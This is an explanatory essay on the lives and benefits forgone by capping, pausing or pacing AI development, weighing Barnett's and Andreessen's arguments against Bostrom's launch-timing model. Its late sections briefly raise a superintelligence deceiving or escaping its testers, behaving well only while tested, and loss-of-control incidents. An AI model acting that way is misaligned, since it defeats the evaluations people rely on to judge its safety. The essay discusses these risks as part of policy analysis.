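# The benefits forgone by capping AI below superhuman level

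## What a cap on AI capability would postpone

A cap on AI capability is an enforced upper limit on how capable general-purpose AI systems may become. A cap at roughly human level would prevent anyone from building superhuman AI until the cap ended. Superhuman AI, which many writers call superintelligence, is general-purpose AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Supporters of a cap fear that such a system would escape human control and that everyone might die as a result. A cap would give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

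Superhuman AI could bring cures, discoveries and wealth as well as danger, and a cap would hold back all of them. These gains are the cap's forgone benefits. The cap postpones them, and people lose them for good if they die first or if the cap never ends.

"Human level" is only an approximate line, because AI already far exceeds people in some fields, such as board games and protein structure prediction, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues noted in *The Problem* (2025). In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". A system that beats every human in one domain but cannot act across domains is a narrow tool. How much benefit a cap would forgo depends heavily on whether it allows such tools.

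### Caps, pauses and slower paces

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. Current proposals for restraint differ in what they would stop and what would allow it to resume.

A cap sets a level of capability that AI may not exceed. The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published on the book's website, would bar states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone in their territory do so. The treaty would have "unlimited duration", with a review conference every three years. Yudkowsky and Soares left out any plan for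 resuming development because they expected agreement on that to be even harder to reach. But they do not want the ban to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds".

MIRI's governance researchers have drafted a similar agreement, which the United States and China would sign first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, less than a tenth of what went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Narrow systems for medical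 diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would stay legal. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have backed a prohibition that would last until the public strongly supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted this condition in a draft bill on data centres.

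A pause stops development at its current level, for a set time or until some condition is met. A 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months. On 3 September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders, in *Pause AI Development NOW*, demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The pause would last until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which makes the ban a permanent cap at about human level. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Sanders was still pressing for it in a Senate speech after the November midterms, as Giella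 reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Sanders had quoted in support of the pause, objected to it. He asked "Pause to do what?", as Tech Times UK reported in *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Patel thought that pausing then would raise the risk of an AI takeover. He would support a pause with a specific purpose, such as making sure that the AIs about to build their own successors are well monitored and aligned.

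Limiting the speed of AI development would still let it continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this "pacing" and says outright that it does not mean halting model training. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan starts with evaluators working inside each company, followed by joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he has reasons both to slow down and to keep going. In his November essay he added legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, and rejected stopping or pausing as "both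 infeasible and undesirable". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors have asked for something similar, a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

If pacing adds a year or two, most benefits come a year or two late. A pause delays benefits by roughly its own length. A cap without an end date could mean losing anything from a few years of benefits to all of them.

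### From 170,000 deaths a day to a cost of delay

People who argue against delay most often quote a death toll. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that if humanity forgoes superintelligence, "170,000 people die every day of disease, aging, and other tragedies". That is about 62 million people a year.

Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day, and expect the annual total to keep rising as the world's population ages. The French demographic institute's table *All countries* lists 8.3 billion people for 2026 and a death rate of 7.7 per 1,000, which works out at 64 million deaths a year. At this background death rate, a person of average risk has about a 1 in 130 chance of dying in each year spent waiting for superhuman AI.

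But the 62 million figure counts everyone who dies in a year, and fewer than that would die because of a year's delay. To estimate how many, we have to multiply the figure by three other numbers.

How much a cap would postpone depends partly on the share of all deaths, including those from car crashes, murder and war as well as cancer and old age, that superhuman AI could prevent. Bostrom expects cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse ageing, which would put the share close to 100%. Anyone who doubts that ageing can be reversed will estimate a much lower share.

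Speed also matters. Even if a superhuman system designed a drug in an afternoon, testing it, manufacturing it and getting it to patients in every country would take years, and people would go on dying in the meantime.

The benefits also depend on the chance that the launch goes well, because nobody is cured if it kills everyone. The usual measure is the catastrophe probability, which is the chance that launching superhuman AI at a given time kills everyone or permanently ends human control. For a count of lives, the first outcome is the one that matters, because people who had lost control might still be alive and might even receive good medicine. The probability also depends on the launch date, which is the reason for waiting. The rate of safety progress is the proportion by which the probability falls with each year of research. At a rate of 10%, a probability of 20% today would fall to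 18% after one year and about 16% after two.

The numbers in this example are made up but not absurd. Suppose superhuman AI is ready to launch today and a cap delays it by ten years. Suppose also that it could prevent 60% of deaths, that its treatments would reach everyone at the same time, five years after launch, and that a launch today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone.

| Step | Assumed value | Deaths left in the count |
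|---|---|---|
| All deaths during the ten-year cap | 62 million a year | 620 million |
| Share that superhuman AI could prevent | 60% | 372 million |
| Part of the decade in which treatments would be available | 5 years of 10 | 186 million |
| Chance that the launch goes well | 80% | 149 million |

About a quarter of the original figure remains, or some 41,000 deaths a day. Over the whole cap, that adds up to roughly two and a half years of all the world's deaths. The total depends heavily on the catastrophe probability in the last row. At 95%, the same cap forgoes saving about 9 million lives. Yudkowsky takes this reasoning to its limit, writing that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence did not kill "exactly the same people".

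The effect of speed is more complicated than the table suggests. When the cap ends after ten years, the five-year wait for treatments is only beginning. On the same assumptions, another 149 million people will die during that wait whom an uncapped world would, with luck, already be saving. Slow delivery therefore mostly shifts the avoidable deaths to later years and to different people. It lowers the total only if ordinary research or narrow tools find the same treatments in the meantime. This shift does undercut a common version of the argument, in which each day of delay kills the people who die on that day. If treatments take five years to arrive, a one-year delay harms people who die in the sixth year after the original launch date, not those who die during the delay itself.

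These calculations exclude the deaths that a failed launch would cause. Those deaths count in favor of a cap, which is meant to prevent them.

### Late benefits and lost ones

Many of the benefits forgone under a cap would only be delayed. If a cap delays a better battery or a mathematical proof by ten years, the loss is limited to those ten years without it. But someone who dies during the delay never benefits, and a cure that arrives later doesn't make up for that death. Amodei mentions that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

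A cap can also deprive everyone of the benefits permanently if it becomes entrenched, meaning that a limit introduced as temporary stays in force after its original reason has lapsed. This possibility greatly affects any estimate of the benefits forgone, because a cap that governments never lift would forgo far more than a delay of any fixed number of years.

Counting deaths prevented is a crude way to measure these benefits, because a treatment that gives a ninety-year-old two more years counts the same as one that gives a child seventy. Health economists therefore use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life weighted by health or quality of life. A year in full health counts as one, and a year that a patient values half as much counts as a half. The child's treatment is then worth up to seventy QALYs and the ninety-year-old's up to two. The choice of unit matters a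 lot here because Bostrom thinks superintelligence could add centuries to a life.

Centuries of extra life may not count in full. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, a good year of life ten years from now counts for about three quarters of one today, and a good year a century from now for about a twentieth. Economists also correct for diminishing marginal utility, which means that each additional unit of income or lifespan adds less value than the one before. A thousand dollars matters far more to a poor family than to a billionaire, and perhaps the nine-hundredth year of life likewise adds less than earlier years. The curvature parameter measures how fast the added value falls. Both corrections reduce the value of superhuman AI's largest benefits, and therefore the loss from waiting for them.

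The deepest disagreement is over whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. Most of the 8.3 billion people now alive will be dead within several decades, so someone who holds this view has a strong reason to hurry if the odds of a safe launch are decent. On the impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people count, including those whose existence depends on our choices. If humanity could last for millions of years, a ten-year delay would lose a tiny fraction of that future, while extinction would lose all of it.

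Bostrom considers only people alive today and concludes that launching superintelligence reasonably soon would raise their life expectancy, even if the probability of catastrophe is high. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other factors would bear on an all-things-considered answer. One of them is the future. He showed in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people alive today should also want to wait, because a launch with present methods would almost certainly kill them. Economists who have modelled the choice find that the answer depends heavily on the curvature parameter, and Amodei hopes to keep most of the benefits by slowing down without stopping. The disagreement is partly about values and partly about facts: how soon superhuman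 AI would reduce deaths, how much narrow tools or existing models could achieve without it, how far a few years of safety work would lower the risk, and whether governments that had imposed a temporary cap would ever lift it.

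## The case that delay costs too many lives

Opponents of a cap often argue that advanced AI would save lives, so each year of delay means more deaths. One of the most careful versions of this argument is *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026) by Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the start-up Mechanize. Barnett does not dismiss the risk of extinction and would accept a delay that removed enough of it, but he favors faster development because he thinks the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it.

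### Barnett's argument from people alive today

If a cure for cancer arrives in five years instead of fifteen, it saves the people who would have died of cancer in the ten years between. Barnett applies the same reasoning to AI, which he expects mainly to do good by speeding up medical progress and giving billions of people much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products. Postponing AI would then be like postponing many cures at once. He also argues that people alive today deserve real weight, even when compared with the vast number who might live in the far future. He concludes that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, because some would die before the cures came and the rest would spend extra years poorer and sicker than necessary.

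Barnett concentrates on the near future partly because he thinks nobody can forecast anything else. Researchers have decades of data on housing, he points out, and still disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. He doubts that anyone would enter a ruinous war because of a calculation about its benefits over the next billion years, and he wants people to judge AI policy by the same standard. (He also argues that AI successors could carry civilization on if humans died out.)

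But his estimate of the harm is too high. He writes that a decade's delay would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and age-related decline that AI might have prevented. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in that decade from all causes, including accidents and violence. A loss on that scale would still be enormous, so the correction does not defeat the argument.

Barnett doubts the claim by supporters of a pause that the extra time would make AI safer. He argues that planes, cars, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions. He thinks AI is following the same path, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at following safety rules. In his view, halting development would mostly interrupt that learning.

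The comparison with aviation fails in the worst case, because engineers can change a design after a plane crash, but nobody would be left to correct the next system if a superhuman one killed everyone. The argument that people learn from using a technology is also stronger against a complete halt than against a cap at human level, because under a cap people could keep using and repairing the systems they already had. What they learned might not carry over to far more capable systems, though.

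Barnett also objects to how a slowdown would be enforced. He argues that slowing down a whole society usually takes regulation from above, which involves coercion. He prefers a presumption of liberty, and he sees no reason to think the world would be better off if Britain had industrialized much more cautiously. Elsewhere he has warned that a pause would probably require surveillance and controls far more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. The coercion would count against a cap even if superhuman AI never cured anything.

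### Andreessen's charge of murder

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made the moral case earlier and much more bluntly. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called developing AI a "moral obligation" to our children and the future in a June 2023 essay. Later that month, Fortune (2023) quoted him calling the fear of AI a "hysterical freakout", which he compared to the Salem witch trials.

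That October, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and calling deaths that the missing AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Narrow tools, which a cap might allow, seem able to reduce at least the deaths from car crashes and friendly fire.

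The word "murder" implies an intent to kill, which supporters of a cap do not have. It also blurs the distinction between harming people and failing to help them. A scientist who retires a year before finding a cure has not killed the patients who needed it. Barnett, who speaks of harm and not of murder, argues that a government that bans AI research does more than decline to help, and is closer to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. That is a good reply to the scientist example, but the surgeon endangers only the patient. If the operation might kill everyone in the hospital, the person who stopped it could be protecting the other patients. Whether a cap wrongs the people who die waiting therefore depends on how dangerous the launch would be.

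Andreessen was still promoting these views in 2026. On 1 January his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) conversation about the manifesto, first released when the manifesto came out. In May, he discussed why he expects AI's long-term impact to be overwhelmingly positive in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). He described AI as adding to human thinking more than replacing it.

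Others made similar arguments. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) answered Bernie Sanders's call for a pause by pointing to medical breakthroughs, better cyber defense and farming improvements that give people more food. It called a pause one of the biggest mistakes the country could make. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post published in November on the forum LessWrong (wolajacy, 2026), reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "If no one builds it, everyone dies." The post accepts that superintelligence carries a moderate risk of catastrophe but considers never building it worse. It also warns that a pause could scare off investors and make AI development very hard to restart.

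### The arithmetic of a pause

A short calculation can test Barnett's argument. During a pause, people die whom earlier AI advances would have saved, but the pause also saves lives if it makes a catastrophe less likely.

If superhuman AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, a pause costs about 60 million lives for each year it lasts. If a catastrophe would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive, each percentage point of risk that the pause removes avoids 83 million expected deaths. A pause then saves lives on balance if

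risk removed > (60 million × years of pause) ÷ 8.3 billion

This comes to about 0.7 percentage points per year. The result depends little on when superhuman AI would otherwise arrive, because people who die before then would die with or without a pause.

Barnett has given his opinion on four possible trades, two in his 2026 essay and two in a forum discussion about pausing. The results of the calculation match his opinion on all four.

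| Length of delay | Risk removed | Deaths from the delay | Expected deaths avoided | Barnett's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 percentage points | 60 million | 830 million | Clearly worthwhile |
| 5 years | 10 percentage points | 300 million | 830 million | Would seriously consider supporting it |
| 10 years | 1 percentage point | 600 million | 83 million | Not worthwhile |
| 5 years | 0.001 percentage points | 300 million | 83,000 | Would oppose it |

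The result depends largely on how much a pause would change the risk. Statisticians know the number of deaths a year fairly precisely, and governments would choose the length of the pause. But nobody can measure how much risk a pause would remove, and the values in Barnett's examples differ by a factor of 10,000. A pause could even increase the risk. If Dwarkesh Patel was right that pausing in September 2026 would have made an AI takeover more likely, that pause would have increased expected deaths through both the delay and the added risk.

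The number of deaths from delay is also an upper estimate. If superhuman AI could prevent only 60% of deaths, each year of delay would lead to 36 million preventable deaths, and a pause would need to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.4 percentage points a year to offset them. Most people who died during a pause would be old, while a catastrophe would kill people of every age. If AI could reverse ageing, an eighty-year-old who died waiting would lose a long life, much as a child would. But if AI could cure diseases and had no effect on ageing, the eighty-year-old would lose perhaps a few years, and the calculation would greatly overstate the harm of delay.

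### Where supporters of waiting disagree

Many people who want to slow AI down accept much of this argument. Amodei writes that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago, and he hopes AI will bring more such advances. Yudkowsky also wants humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually. Many supporters of waiting care about people alive today, including themselves and their families.

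Barnett argues that anyone who fears AI should also expect great benefits from it. Nearly every account of how AI could cause human extinction assumes an extraordinarily capable system. In Yudkowsky's scenario, for instance, AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living things. People could use technology that powerful to cure ageing.

The same reasoning creates a difficulty for Andreessen, who calls the fear of AI hysteria. Anyone who expects AI to transform medicine should also take its capacity for harm seriously. Whether such a system is more likely to help or to harm depends on its goals and who controls it, and alignment researchers want time to work on that. The harm could also come sooner than the medical benefits, because a hostile system would not have to wait for clinical trials.

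Nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human being, so the deaths Barnett attributes to delay are a forecast, as are deaths from an AI catastrophe. His argument can seem to treat only the catastrophe as speculative, because he contrasts "massive, concrete harms" to living people with benefits that are "extremely speculative". But the benefits he calls speculative are those that would take billions of years to arrive in full. He counts the possible deaths of eight billion living people at full weight, which is why he would accept a year's delay to remove ten percentage points of risk. Medicine also has a long record of turning new knowledge into longer lives, whereas there is no precedent for AI wiping out humanity. Medicine's record is a good reason to expect some benefit from superhuman AI, but it is much weaker evidence for an end to ageing, which accounts for most of the estimated harm from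 delay.

Supporters of waiting reject the premises that catastrophe is unlikely and that waiting would barely reduce its probability. Barnett admits that his case depends heavily on the first. He points out that current models behave well in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that they are only pretending. But people can still correct these models when something goes wrong, and they may not be able to correct a superhuman system. Some current models have already been hard to control. Sanders cited loss-of-control incidents in his call for a pause, while the Cato Institute treated them as a chance to learn.

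Some researchers think the danger is far greater. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers proceed as fast as they can. Christiano wants to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced models until security and alignment are ready. If a disaster killed everyone, half of the people who died during a pause would have died anyway, so a ten-year pause would cause about 300 million additional deaths instead of 600 million. If the pause lowered the risk from 50% to 30%, it would avoid roughly 1.7 billion expected deaths.

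People also disagree about whether a pause could lower the risk that far. Barnett thinks delay would barely help, while the forecaster Eli Lifland thinks a long enough delay could. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. He concludes that governments should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a long international slowdown. In the simple calculation above, a twenty-year slowdown would save lives on balance if it removed more than about 14 percentage points of risk. A reduction that large would be impossible if the risk is as low as Barnett believes, but easily achievable if Christiano's estimate is right and the extra years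 of research are productive.

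## Bostrom's model of when to launch

Comparing the deaths from a delay with the risk it removes shows whether a pause of a given length saves lives, but not which length is best. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait if each year of waiting makes the launch safer but some of them die in the meantime.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have an operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk each day of a fatal heart attack. Surgery could kill the patient or bring many more years in better health. A more skillful surgeon may become available later, which is a reason to wait, though not for too long. Bostrom rejects the comparison some critics make between AI development and Russian roulette, since forgoing superintelligence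 would not make anyone safe and everyone now alive would still be on course to die within decades.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's focus on people alive today single-minded. In the model, a catastrophe means the launch kills everyone. The launch is modeled as a single event, although Bostrom grants that the real process may be gradual.

### The go/no-go test

The simplest version offers two options: launch now or never launch. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With superintelligence, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average, since 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone,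 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit is so high because the potential gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself proved untreatable, people would be choosing between 40 years and a chance of 60, and the limit would drop to 33%. If quality of life also doubled, the limit would rise to 67%, and if it increased tenfold, to 93%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative figure because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but both that figure and the 97% limit depend on ending ageing.

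The test also ignores the option of launching later. A launch with a 90% risk today passes it easily. But ten years of safety work that cut the remaining risk by 10% a year would lower it to about 31%, and almost everyone would prefer to wait for that.

In the working paper, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the forum version, he writes "plausible" instead. The weaker word fits better, because the result depends on how much longer people would live and on how fast waiting reduces the risk.

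### How long to wait

The paper's first appendix finds the best launch date by combining two effects of waiting. The risk of launching falls as researchers make progress, but fewer people are still alive to benefit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| t | Years from now until the launch | To be chosen |
| m₀ | Yearly death rate before the launch | 1/40, or 2.5% |
| m₁ | Yearly death rate after a successful launch | 1/1,400, or about 0.07% |
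| p₀ | Chance that a launch today would kill everyone | Varies |
| g | Rate of safety progress: the share by which that chance falls each year | Varies |
| r | The same rate in continuous form, −ln(1 − g) | 0.105 when g is 10% |

A launch after t years has a chance p₀e^(−rt) of killing everyone. Someone alive today has a chance e^(−m₀t) of living until then. The average number of years that person can still expect is therefore

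E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × (1 ÷ m₁)

The part before the plus sign counts the ordinary years before the launch. The rest multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Launching later raises the chance that it goes well but lowers the chance of living to see it.

At the best date, one more year of waiting would gain exactly as much as it cost. To find it, set the derivative of E(t) to zero and cancel the common factors, which leaves

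p₀e^(−rt) = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The left side is the risk that remains at launch. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough that the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best date to launch is when it reaches 0.0243 ÷ 0.1304, or about 18.6%. That takes 9.4 years if a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and about eight months if it would carry a 20% risk.

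Both launches happen at the same remaining risk because the starting risk, p₀, does not appear on the right side of the condition. The decision on any date depends only on whether the benefit of waiting another year outweighs the loss. At a risk of 18.6%, another year of safety work removes about two percentage points of risk. During that year 2.5% of people die, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the loss is also about two percentage points. The starting risk only determines how long it takes for the risk to fall to 18.6%. For the same reason, someone who reran the calculation five years later would get the same launch date.

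An 18.6% chance of killing everyone is slightly higher than the chance of dying in one round of Russian roulette with a single bullet in six chambers. Bostrom's surgery analogy explains why people might accept so large a risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had earlier weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers to humanity that build up while waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily launch risks of a few percent could be rational to take, and warned that selfish actors should accept even higher ones. Bostrom's model allows much more risk because it counts ordinary deaths, which are far more common than threats to the whole species.

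The benefit of waiting also differs between the two cases. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. With a starting risk of 20%, waiting eight months adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120. The exact delay therefore makes little difference near the boundary between waiting and launching.

The rate of safety progress has a less obvious effect. The formula gives these results when the starting risk is 50%:

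| Safety progress per year | Remaining risk at which launching is best | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

If safety improves by 1% a year, waiting another year would reduce the 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while the loss from deaths during that year would be more than twice as large. Waiting therefore isn't worthwhile, even at such a high risk. At 90% a year, the risk falls from 50% to 5% in one year and to 0.5% in two, leaving little reason to wait longer. The longest delays occur between these rates, peaking at about 9.6 years when safety improves by 7% or 8% a year.

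Delays of several decades appear only when the starting risk is extreme and progress is slow. At a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years. With no progress at all, the best choice is to launch immediately if the risk is below 97% and never if it is above, exactly as in the go/no-go test. (One entry in Bostrom's own table of delays seems to be a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives about 31.)

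Fast and slow progress thus both favor an early launch, but the outcomes are very different. When progress is fast, people launch because the system has become safe, whereas when it is slow, they launch because they no longer expect to make it much safer.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

In the basic model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year, quality of life is left out, and 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one after another. The table shows the best delays at 10% safety progress a year, and each row adds a change to the model in the row above.

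| What the model includes | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing marginal utility | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the best delay because it reduces the value of the years gained by a successful launch. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count for only about 33 present years, while an ordinary remaining life of 40 years counts for about 18. In the go/no-go test, that would lower the acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%. Discounting matters most when safety progress is slow. With a 50% risk and progress of 1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

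The prospect of a better life after the launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if life became 10,000 times as good, people would still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. With a 3% discount rate and 10% safety progress, no improvement in quality could justify an immediate launch at a risk above about 34%. Quality also changes the effect of discounting. Once life after the launch is good enough, a higher discount rate shortens the best delay, because impatient people want that life sooner. If life becomes twice as good and the starting risk is 50%, the best delay is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

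Diminishing marginal utility makes people more cautious. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once. He sets the curvature parameter at 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people value length of life. At that value, a life 35 times as long is only about 14 times as good. This changes the best delay only modestly, and the remaining risk at launch stays close to one in five, at 17.9% if the starting risk was 20% and 20.6% if it was 50%.

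### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models above, superintelligence is ready to launch today and safety improves at a constant rate, neither of which is realistic. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to build the system (Phase 1) from any deliberate pause between building it and launching it (Phase 2).

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, so Bostrom expects moderate progress on safety. Once the real system exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety work. He expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a period of rapid progress that slows once researchers have solved the easier problems.

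In his schedule for Phase 2, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured anything like them. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years. At a constant 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

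The best pauses often end when progress slows. If the system already exists and carries a 20% risk, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast period ends. At 80% risk, it lasts 6.3 years, until progress drops to 2%. If the system is still five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until it arrives, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is again 1.3 years.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well. In the same five-year example, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch, which is 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the decision-maker should reach the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before full deployment. But if the starting risk in the example is 95%, building sooner brings no benefit, and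 the best plan is to use all five years of Phase 1 and then pause for another five.

This is an argument against a cap at human level, which would stop development in Phase 1, before the rapid safety progress that Bostrom expects once the system exists. But the argument holds only if people can build a superintelligence without launching it. If the system could deceive its testers or escape from them, much of the danger would arrive during Phase 2, and a pause then would come too late. Researchers under a cap would also still have human-level systems, which could do some of the safety work that Bostrom expects in Phase 2.

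The death rate could also change before the launch. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of superintelligence are more likely to raise it quickly than to lower it, because they could help people make bioweapons or start wars, while new medicines need years of trials. If the death rate doubled once the system existed, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead cut deaths before the launch to the level he expects from superintelligence, people would have much less reason to hurry, because they would already expect to live for centuries. The best pause at a 50% risk would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, and to about 15 if the discount rate were 1.5% instead of 3%.

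The last extension adds safety tests. The decision-maker does not know the risk and considers seven values, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk has a 30% chance of failing each test. If they ran a single test right away, a pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of setting a date in advance. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the average launch with testing ranges from two years earlier to two years later than with the best fixed pause.

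A rule like that seems better than a cap with a fixed end date, provided the tests are informative and governments act on the results. Bostrom deliberately models weak tests, which can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. He also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones, so his model leaves out systems that recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his models someone can choose the launch date, but in reality nobody fully controls it, and an attempt to delay could backfire, for instance by leading to a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that these leads are currently a few months,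 far shorter than most of the delays in his tables.

### Checking the death rate

The assumption that matters most for short delays is the constant death rate of 2.5% a year. This rate follows from the average of 40 remaining years, but applied to 8.3 billion people it implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, compared with an actual figure of roughly 62 million. The model therefore overstates the loss from the first year of waiting by a factor of more than three.

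The gap narrows over time because the people in the model get older. The person-affecting view excludes babies born after today, so the average age of the people it counts rises every year, and so does their death rate. If they die at only 0.75% a year now but have 40 years left on average, their death rate must eventually climb well above 2.5%. Bostrom's constant rate gets the average remaining lifespan right but puts too many deaths in the early years, which matter most for a delay of a decade or so.

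A rough correction is possible. Suppose the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by 3.8% a year, which keeps the average remaining life at 40 years. It would then reach 2.5% after about 33 years. The condition for the best launch date has the same form as before, with the death rate of that year in place of m₀. At 10% safety progress a year, the results are:

| Death rate among people alive today | Delay from a 50% risk | Delay from a 20% risk | Remaining risk at launch |
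|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% throughout (Bostrom) | 9.4 years | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 0.75%, rising 3.8% a year | About 15 years | About 8 years | About 10% and 8% |
| 0.75% throughout | About 20 years | About 11 years | About 6% |

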